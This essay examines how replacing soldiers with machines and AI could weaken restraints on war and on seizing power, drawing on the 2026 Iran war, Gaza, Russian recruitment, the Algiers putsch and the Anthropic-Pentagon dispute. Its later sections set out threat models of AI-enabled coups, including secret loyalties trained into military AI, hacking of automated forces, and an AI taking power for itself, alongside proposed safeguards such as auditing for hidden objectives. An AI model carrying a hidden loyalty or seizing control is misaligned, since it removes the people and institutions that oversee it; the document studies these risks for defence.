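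The power to refuse funding for a war is hard to use. The military can keep fighting for a while with money and weapons it already has, and politicians who refuse funding risk blame for abandoning the troops. A force of machines might make refusal easier, because fewer soldiers would depend on the money. Such a force would also depend heavily on spending, since the government has to keep replacing the machines it loses.

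How much voters mind the expense depends on when they have to pay. The $67 billion comes to about $200 for every American, but if the government borrows the money, voters don't have to pay it right away. Adam Smith argued in 1776 that governments would start fewer wars, and end them sooner, if they had to pay for them with taxes raised during the war.

Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps tested this idea in *Borrowing Support for War* (2017), using survey experiments in the United States and Britain. People were less willing to support a war paid for by taxes than one paid for by government borrowing. This was true across political parties and types of war. Borrowing therefore gives leaders more freedom to fight, much as a volunteer army does.

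American governments have increasingly avoided war taxes. The government raised taxes for the Korean War, and in 1968 President Lyndon Johnson signed a 10 per cent surcharge on income tax, partly to pay for Vietnam. George W. Bush cut taxes in 2003, the year he invaded Iraq. Rich countries can usually borrow enough for a small war, although lenders will eventually demand higher interest from a government that borrows too much. A single experiment cannot show how much longer people will support a war when they don't have to pay for it yet.

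If machines replace soldiers, more of the burden of war will fall on the budget, and governments can postpone much of that burden by borrowing. Voters would then face neither a draft nor a tax bill, and would have little personal reason to object to the war unless the enemy could hurt them in some other way.

### Retaliation against the economy and bases

Iran hurt Americans by closing the strait, which made fuel more expensive. This affected them much as a war tax would have, since drivers paid more to fill up and people who did not drive paid more for goods delivered by truck. In late March, 56 per cent of Americans expected the war to harm their own finances, far more than will ever know a soldier who died in it.

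A government cannot escape this kind of retaliation by using machines. If robots had done all the American fighting, oil would still have gone above $100 a barrel. Gartzke expected a weaker side that cannot reach enemy soldiers to attack something else, as Iran did with shipping. Those attacks put pressure on American voters without killing Americans at home. Such deaths might have rallied voters behind the war.

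Expensive fuel made people want the war to end, but many were unwilling to give Iran much in return. In mid-March, two-thirds of Americans wanted to end the war quickly even if the United States did not achieve all its goals. But in late April, with the ceasefire in place, 48 per cent wanted to accept a worse deal for the sake of peace, while 46 per cent wanted to push for a better one even if it meant more fighting.

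Few opponents could copy Iran's strategy. The Taliban and the Iraqi insurgents did not control a major trade route, nor would most groups that a strong state might fight in a small war. Closing the strait also hurts countries outside the war, some of which might otherwise sympathize with Iran. Economic retaliation is therefore most useful to states located on major trade routes, and perhaps to groups that can attack shipping or launch serious cyberattacks.

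Iran also attacked the bases the United States was fighting from. Aircraft and missile defences need people to arm, repair and operate them, and those people are in danger even if nobody crosses the front line. PBS reported that one of the soldiers who died in Jordan was Isabella Gonzales, a 19-year-old private in an air and missile defence command. More than half of the American wounded were hurt after fighting resumed in July. Robots could take over some jobs on a base, but to keep everyone out of range, a government would have to operate from much farther away.

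A military can also run short of machines. Iran and its allies shot down many of America's Reapers, large remotely piloted aircraft that fly slowly and often low. Others crashed when their operators lost contact with them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the war and years of aid to Ukraine had drained American stocks of several weapons, and that the shortages had narrowed Trump's military options. Voters may hardly notice the loss of a Reaper, but it still matters to commanders who cannot replace it. An actor with the resources to build machines quickly would be less constrained by such losses.

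### Do voters mind killing foreign civilians?

A war without friendly deaths can still kill many people on the other side. Johns and Davies's experiments showed that foreign civilian deaths can lower support for using force. Describing the victims in more human terms, or changing their religion, changed the effect little. Johns and Davies concluded that people were responding mainly to the number of deaths, not to how closely they identified with the dead.

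If that is right, a government gains little by portraying the victims as unlike its own citizens, but it could gain a lot by keeping the toll out of the news. Participants in an experiment have to read the toll, but during a real war the public might never see it, or might believe an official who says it is false.

Polls on the Iran war contain only hints of concern for Iranians. In May most Americans said the administration had not done enough to limit civilian casualties, but the question covered American civilians as well as Iranian ones. When Trump threatened in April that "a whole civilization will die tonight", 75 per cent reacted negatively, including almost half of his supporters. Pollsters otherwise asked very little about Iranians, so there is no good estimate of how many people opposed the war for their sake.

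Concern for foreign civilians can also weaken when soldiers' lives are at stake. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and that invading Iran would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. About 60 per cent approved of ending the war with a nuclear strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians. The result suggests that many Americans would accept a very large number of foreign deaths to save a much smaller number of their own soldiers, though it is easier to approve of such a strike in a survey than to order one.

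Replacing soldiers with machines would remove that trade-off. A government could no longer defend a bombing by saying that it saved its own troops, so voters might become less tolerant of civilian deaths. Similarly, Walsh and Schulzke found that people wanted to pay more compensation after a drone strike than after an equally accurate strike by a piloted aircraft. Such attitudes would restrain a government only if people knew about the deaths and did not see the enemy's civilians as a threat.

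### Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza began after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages on 7 October 2023. By the ceasefire of October 2025, Gaza's health ministry had counted more than 67,000 Palestinian dead. The ministry does not separate fighters from civilians, but women, children and elderly people made up roughly half of the dead it had identified. Israel lost fewer than 500 soldiers in its ground operations in Gaza.

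Israel has competitive elections, a lively press and a long tradition of protest, but concern for Palestinian civilians did little to stop the war in Gaza. In a Pew survey in early 2024, 39 per cent of Israelis said the military response had been about right, 34 per cent said it had not gone far enough and 19 per cent said it had gone too far. In the summer of 2025 the Israel Democracy Institute found that 79 per cent of Jewish Israelis were not very troubled, or not troubled at all, by reports of famine and suffering among Palestinians in Gaza. Most Arab citizens of Israel were troubled by them.

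Most Israelis eventually wanted the war to end, mainly because of the danger to the hostages. Pressure from Trump helped bring about the ceasefire. A democracy that depends on an ally for weapons can face more restraint from that ally than from its own voters.

These results fit poorly with the experiments by Johns and Davies, in which the victims' identity hardly mattered. But their participants read about hypothetical operations, while Israelis had just suffered the deadliest attack in their country's history, and many saw the war as a fight for survival. Israeli television also showed relatively little of the suffering in Gaza, and many Israelis distrusted the health ministry's figures.

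Israelis have reacted differently before. In September 1982, during the war in Lebanon, a militia allied with Israel massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. A crowd that organizers put at 400,000 gathered in Tel Aviv to demand an inquiry, and the defence minister, Ariel Sharon, eventually lost his post. Many Israelis already regarded Lebanon as a war of choice. Concern for foreign civilians may therefore restrain a democracy when its citizens think it could have avoided the war, but Gaza suggests that this restraint can fail almost completely once they feel that their own safety is at stake.

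## What depends on soldiers' consent

A ruler who can ignore voters still needs soldiers' consent. People can withhold it by not joining, dodging a call-up, refusing an order or turning their weapons on those in charge. A small number can be enough, as in Portugal in 1974, when a few hundred officers organized a coup.

### What Russia pays for soldiers

By September 2022, seven months after invading Ukraine, Russia was short of soldiers, and President Vladimir Putin ordered a call-up of 300,000 reservists. Hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country within weeks, and some of those who stayed set fire to recruitment offices. The army still got the men, but the government has mostly relied on paid volunteers since then, which suggests that it wanted to avoid another call-up.

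Payments have kept the army supplied through enormous losses. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Russia had suffered nearly 1.2 million casualties by the end of 2025. As many as 325,000 of them were deaths, more than five times the American toll in Vietnam. Kluge (2026), in *Russian recruitment slows in November, but costs remain high*, used regional budgets to estimate how many people have signed up and what they cost:

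| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed, January–November | 371,000 | 327,000 |
| Average regional signing bonus, 1 December | 1.28 million roubles | 1.68 million roubles |
| Recruitment spending in 40-odd regions, January–November | 221 billion roubles | 283 billion roubles |

Recruits get another 400,000 roubles from the federal government, which brings the average bonus to roughly a year and a half of ordinary wages. Kluge expects the total cost of recruitment to pass 1 trillion roubles in 2026, or about 2.8 million for each new soldier. Russia can afford this, since it is about 2 per cent of planned federal spending that year.

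Bonuses rose by 31 per cent while the number of contracts fell by 12 per cent, so Russia may be running low on men willing to fight for money. But some regions may have met their targets, and RFE/RL's *Why Are Russian Regions Cutting Signing Bonuses For Soldiers Heading To Ukraine?* points to a sharply slowing economy. The Defence Ministry's view is unclear. On 4 December it proposed raising the federal bonus to 600,000 roubles, then withdrew the plan within hours, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Defense Ministry proposed bigger bonuses for new soldiers* (2026).

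Many of Russia's soldiers chose to enlist, often for money such as a signing bonus, but have served under compulsion ever since. Under a 2022 decree, contracts generally run until the government declares the mobilization over, so a soldier who changes his mind cannot legally leave. Thousands have faced trial for leaving anyway.

People also refuse to serve in wars of survival, so a shortage of willing soldiers can hurt a country defending itself as much as its attacker. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for some 2 million men who had avoided the draft.

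### The conscripts at Algiers

On the night of 21 April 1961, Maurice Challe, a former commander of French forces in Algeria, launched a putsch with other generals to stop Charles de Gaulle from giving Algeria up. Paratroopers of the Foreign Legion took the main government buildings in Algiers within hours. The generals then needed the support of the rest of the army, which was mostly conscripts.

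Two days later de Gaulle went on television and radio in his general's uniform and forbade soldiers to obey the rebels. Conscripts across Algeria heard him on their transistor radios. Many stayed in their barracks or stopped doing the work the rebels needed, and in some units they locked up officers who had joined the putsch. Airmen flew transport planes to France, which left the rebels fewer planes to carry paratroopers to Paris. The putsch collapsed within five days, with one soldier dead.

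It is hard to say how much of this the conscripts achieved, because many senior officers also hesitated or stayed loyal. The conscripts had an easier choice than most soldiers who refuse orders, since their head of state was telling them to disobey and most of them wanted to go home. They had followed orders for years in a war in which the army tortured prisoners. Still, they helped protect an elected president from his own generals, a benefit of soldiers' consent unrelated to casualties.

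### Wagner's mutiny

Mercenaries can turn on the government that pays them. In June 2023 Russia's Defence Ministry ordered volunteer fighters to sign contracts with it, which would have ended Yevgeny Prigozhin's control of his Wagner company. On 24 June Prigozhin's men took over the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several aircraft. Few regular units joined them or tried to stop them. Prigozhin called off the advance about 200 kilometres from the capital after negotiating a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later.

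The mutiny exposed a weakness in Putin's way of avoiding public anger. The government had spared other Russians by using mercenaries and prisoners for some of the worst fighting, but this had also let a businessman build an army loyal to him. The mutiny did not end the war or visibly change how Russia fought it.

### How often do soldiers refuse?

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) contains the best-known evidence that refusal can bring down governments. They compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and the violent ones 26 per cent. They argue this is partly because soldiers and police are more willing to change sides when facing an unarmed crowd. Campaigns that won over members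 of the security forces were much more likely to succeed.

Some of the link between defections and a campaign's success probably exists because soldiers have good reason to abandon a ruler who already looks doomed. But defections very likely have some effect of their own, because a ruler whose troops will not fire has few other ways to clear protesters from a square.

Most soldiers obey most orders, including terrible ones. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army replaced him, and his troops went in with the others. Charli Carpenter, writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, argues that more war crimes result from state orders, and fewer from the failings of individual soldiers, than people think. She cites research by Alexander Downes, who found that democracies were at least as likely as other states to attack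 civilians in wars between states, because elected leaders were desperate to win quickly. If soldiers in democracies regularly refused such orders, democracies should have been less likely to attack civilians.

American soldiers' views of the 2026 war with Iran also show how far disapproval is from refusal. Responsible Statecraft's *Plurality of active-duty service members oppose Iran war* (2026) describes a September poll, published in October, for Common Defense, a progressive veterans' group that endorses Democratic candidates:

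| Group | People surveyed | View of using the military in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Currently serving | 156 | 48% opposed, 32% in favour |
| Veterans | 431 | 44% opposed, 53% in favour |
| Immediate family of serving members | 144 | opposed by a margin of 38 points |

The sponsor had an interest in finding opposition, although 47 per cent of the respondents were Republicans. The poll included only 156 serving members, so the margin of error on their 16-point gap is about 14 points even if the sample was random. It is decent evidence that many serving Americans disliked the war, but it doesn't reliably show how many. Because these respondents were still serving during the war, their dislike is more likely to affect the government later, when they decide whether to re-enlist.

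### An army that needs no persuading

Heather Roff, also writing on Duck of Minerva, argued in 2016 that people debating autonomous weapons had largely neglected how rulers could use them at home. She started from the theory that leaders stay in power by rewarding the people who keep them there, including the police and soldiers who frighten everyone else. These enforcers may change sides if they don't get the money and status they want. A ruler with autonomous weapons linked to surveillance systems could stop rewarding them, and might also frighten former supporters into obeying.

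One objection to Roff's argument is that a ruler would still need officials and institutions made up of people. She accepted this but replied that nobody has yet seen a system of repression that did not rely on people to carry it out, so past experience may be a bad guide. She also accepted that people might eventually rise up against such a system. Salinas (2024), a serving US Army officer, makes a similar argument in *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?* He writes that American soldiers learn that they do not have to follow unlawful orders, whereas a dictator with autonomous forces would not have to worry that those forces would hesitate to kill protesters.

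A reader who commented on Roff's post pointed out that even partial automation would shrink the loyal force a regime needs. Suppose a ruler needs ten units to put down a protest, and each unit has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If machines cut the number of units needed to two, the chance rises to 49 per cent. The real numbers could be very different, because refusals can spread from one unit to the next and rulers can send the units they trust most. But a ruler who needs fewer units can be more selective about which ones to send.

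### AI loyal to one person

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, extend the argument to democracies. They expect that AI will eventually surpass top human experts at weapons design, planning and hacking, and control robots that can fully replace soldiers. At present, anyone who wants to seize power by force needs soldiers to cooperate, and in mature democracies soldiers rarely do. Davidson and his co-authors describe four ways around them:

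- *Open loyalty.* A head of state insists, as commander-in-chief, that military AI follow presidential orders. The developers train it to obey both the law and the president, without settling which comes first.
- *Secret loyalty.* An executive at an AI company has its AI researchers build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which pass it on until the military buys one.
- *Hacking.* A small group with much better hacking tools than anyone else takes over some of the army's machines and disables others. This is easier if most of them share the same software.
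- *A secret build-up.* A company or official uses automated factories to build a private force without workers who could report it.

Only part of the army would have to be automated, because coups can succeed with very few troops as long as the rest stay out of the way. Davidson and colleagues cite coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey and ten in Ghana. These examples also weaken their argument a little. If ten people can be enough, a shortage of willing soldiers was never what protected those countries. Democracies are usually protected because the rest of the army would intervene. Machines would make a coup much easier if they could prevent this intervention, for example by making up most of the army.

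*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower process that could happen without a coup or anyone intending harm. States have served their citizens partly because they depended on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over that work, a state could keep its elections and courts but have less and less reason to act on what its people want.

Military service is probably a minor part of what protects citizens' political rights. Fewer than one American in 200 is on active duty, and the United States has not drafted anyone since the early 1970s, yet its citizens have kept those rights. A government that no longer needed soldiers would therefore do less harm to them than one that no longer needed taxpayers either. Davidson and colleagues compare a government that needs neither to oil states, which can fund themselves from one industry and need not answer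 to the people they would otherwise tax.

### War abroad and force at home

Replacing soldiers with machines has different consequences in a foreign war and at home. In a foreign war, a shortage of soldiers limits how long a government can fight and how much ground it can hold. Machines would ease that limit, but the enemy would still fight back. Voters, legislators and lenders could still object, and an elected government that fought a foolish war could lose the next election.

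A leader who uses force at home may be trying to prevent that election. If the leader succeeds, the other restraints disappear too, so the loss of soldiers' consent could do more lasting damage at home than abroad.

Soldiers are also more likely to refuse orders at home, where the people they face speak their language and may include relatives. In the Common Defense poll, more respondents opposed than supported using the military for domestic policing, although a majority supported deploying it on the border.

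Controlling an unarmed crowd would also be easier for machines than fighting an army. A crowd cannot jam a robot's radio link or destroy the robot with drones, as both armies do in Ukraine, and the government's repair shops would be close by. A ruler could therefore automate repression with machines that would be useless against a modern army. But such machines could not easily run a city, and a general strike could still hurt a ruler who depends on human workers.

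### Operators, engineers and suppliers

Machines still need people to steer, build and repair them, and those people could refuse, as soldiers could. Governments also have to recruit operators. When St. Petersburg cut its signing bonus in November 2026, recruiters said people who signed up as drone operators might get an extra 600,000 roubles, according to Meduza's *St. Petersburg cuts military enlistment bonus to 400,000 rubles* (2026).

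However, operators may be easier to control than soldiers. The same reader of Roff's post noted that a regime would need fewer of them, could check their work through digital records, and could keep them in a few buildings where a small number of armed loyalists could watch them all.

Engineers have refused military work with mixed success. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested, Google decided not to renew a contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

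In 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company with a $200 million Pentagon contract, refused the Pentagon's demand for permission to use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. It would not allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) notes that Anthropic's proposed contract terms would have kept a person in the "kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to a strike.

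Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons in remarks broadcast by WBUR (2026). He said current AI was nowhere near reliable enough for such weapons. He also worried about who would oversee a large army of drones or robots with no human soldiers deciding whom to shoot, a concern close to Roff's.

The government responded forcefully:

1. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened either to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" or to compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, according to the Cato Institute.
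2. On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) records. The Pentagon applied the "supply chain risk" label in March.
3. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one version of the label and blocked Trump's ban. The judge found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and called its measures "illegal and baseless" (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)).
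4. In September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel label under a different law, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that an overly constrained AI model might shut down in the middle of a military operation.

Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business. The Pentagon seems to have lost much less. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 10 September that the Pentagon's technology chief had confirmed that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had left Anthropic. The Pentagon also had contracts with OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to records that Biddle (2026) obtained through a lawsuit for *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Even if every large company refused,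 the Pentagon would still have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It had already deployed dozens of them, according to Schneier on Security's *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026). The essay calls Amodei's stance admirable but mostly posturing, since the publicity may have been worth the lost contracts.

One supplier's refusal is a weak restraint as long as a government can buy something similar elsewhere. It would be stronger if one company were far ahead of the rest, but that company would then have a veto over an elected government's army. Davidson and colleagues list the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so giving them more power over the military could replace one danger with another. A supplier also usually has to decide before it knows what the orders will be, whereas a soldier can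 refuse when told to fire.

### Which governments and groups would gain most

The effect of replacing soldiers depends on who now has the power to refuse:

| Actor | Whose refusal matters now | What machines could change |
|---|---|---|
| Elected government | Volunteers, reservists and officers | Wars become easier to staff, and a leader who wanted to stay in power illegally would need fewer accomplices |
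| Autocracy run by a party or officers | Officers and senior officials, who can remove the leader | Whoever controls the machines could escape the others' control |
| Personal dictatorship | Guards, police and hired soldiers | The ruler could spend less on keeping them loyal and fear them less |
| Resource-rich group without a state | Mercenaries, staff and suppliers | The group could build a force without recruiting an army |

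Elected governments fighting abroad would probably change least if machines replaced soldiers, because rich countries can usually pay enough volunteers to fight a small war. Russia's experience suggests that even a much larger war may not exhaust the supply of volunteers for years. Machines would help these governments more by reducing deaths than by reducing the need for recruits.

Personal dictators have more to gain from replacing their guards with machines, since those guards are often the people best placed to overthrow them. But the dictator then has to trust whoever programs and maintains the machines. If the machines come from another country, that country may be able to switch them off. Centrally controlled machines may also be easier to take over than an army, because a rival who can issue the commands does not have to win over any soldiers.

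Robot forces would make the biggest difference to small groups with large resources, if those groups could build them. Prigozhin had money and a private army, but his men could still have deserted, a risk that a company with a robot army would not face. The company would still need factories, energy and a place to hide them, and Ukraine's ground robots currently come from more than 200 companies. Until a single organization can automate all that work, a secret build-up is much less plausible than an official misusing forces that the state already has.

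### Building refusal into the machines

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards for governments and AI developers:

- No single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup, and important orders should need approval from several officials.
- AI systems should follow the law and decline to help with a coup.
- Armed forces should use AI from several independent developers to build their systems.
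- Independent auditors should look for secret loyalties, with access to the model and its training data. In one experiment, auditors who could see the training data found a hidden objective that a team without it missed.

These measures could conflict with military needs. Requiring several approvals slows an army down, which matters if its opponent's machines act in seconds. A commander may also not trust a weapon that assesses whether an order is lawful, especially in a constitutional crisis when courts and politicians disagree. The majority in the Anthropic case worried about a similar failure. A model that declines an order could prevent a coup, but it could also lose a battle, and its designers cannot foresee every situation it will face.

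A leader who wants power could also remove the safeguards first. Davidson and his co-authors accept this but think many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose, so even removable safeguards would help. Their view is reasonable, since the generals in Algiers gave up quickly once the army did not follow them.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *AI-enabled coups*, argued that a coup leader who replaces people with AI has to trust the AI, and may have nobody left to stop it from taking power for itself. That risk might deter a sensible plotter, but it makes an attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

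Machines could in principle restrain governments better than soldiers do. Most soldiers obey unlawful orders, while a well-designed machine might reject them every time, and the threat of punishment would not deter it. Some democracies might buy such machines, but a ruler who wanted to fire on protesters would have good reason to buy machines that would carry out the order.
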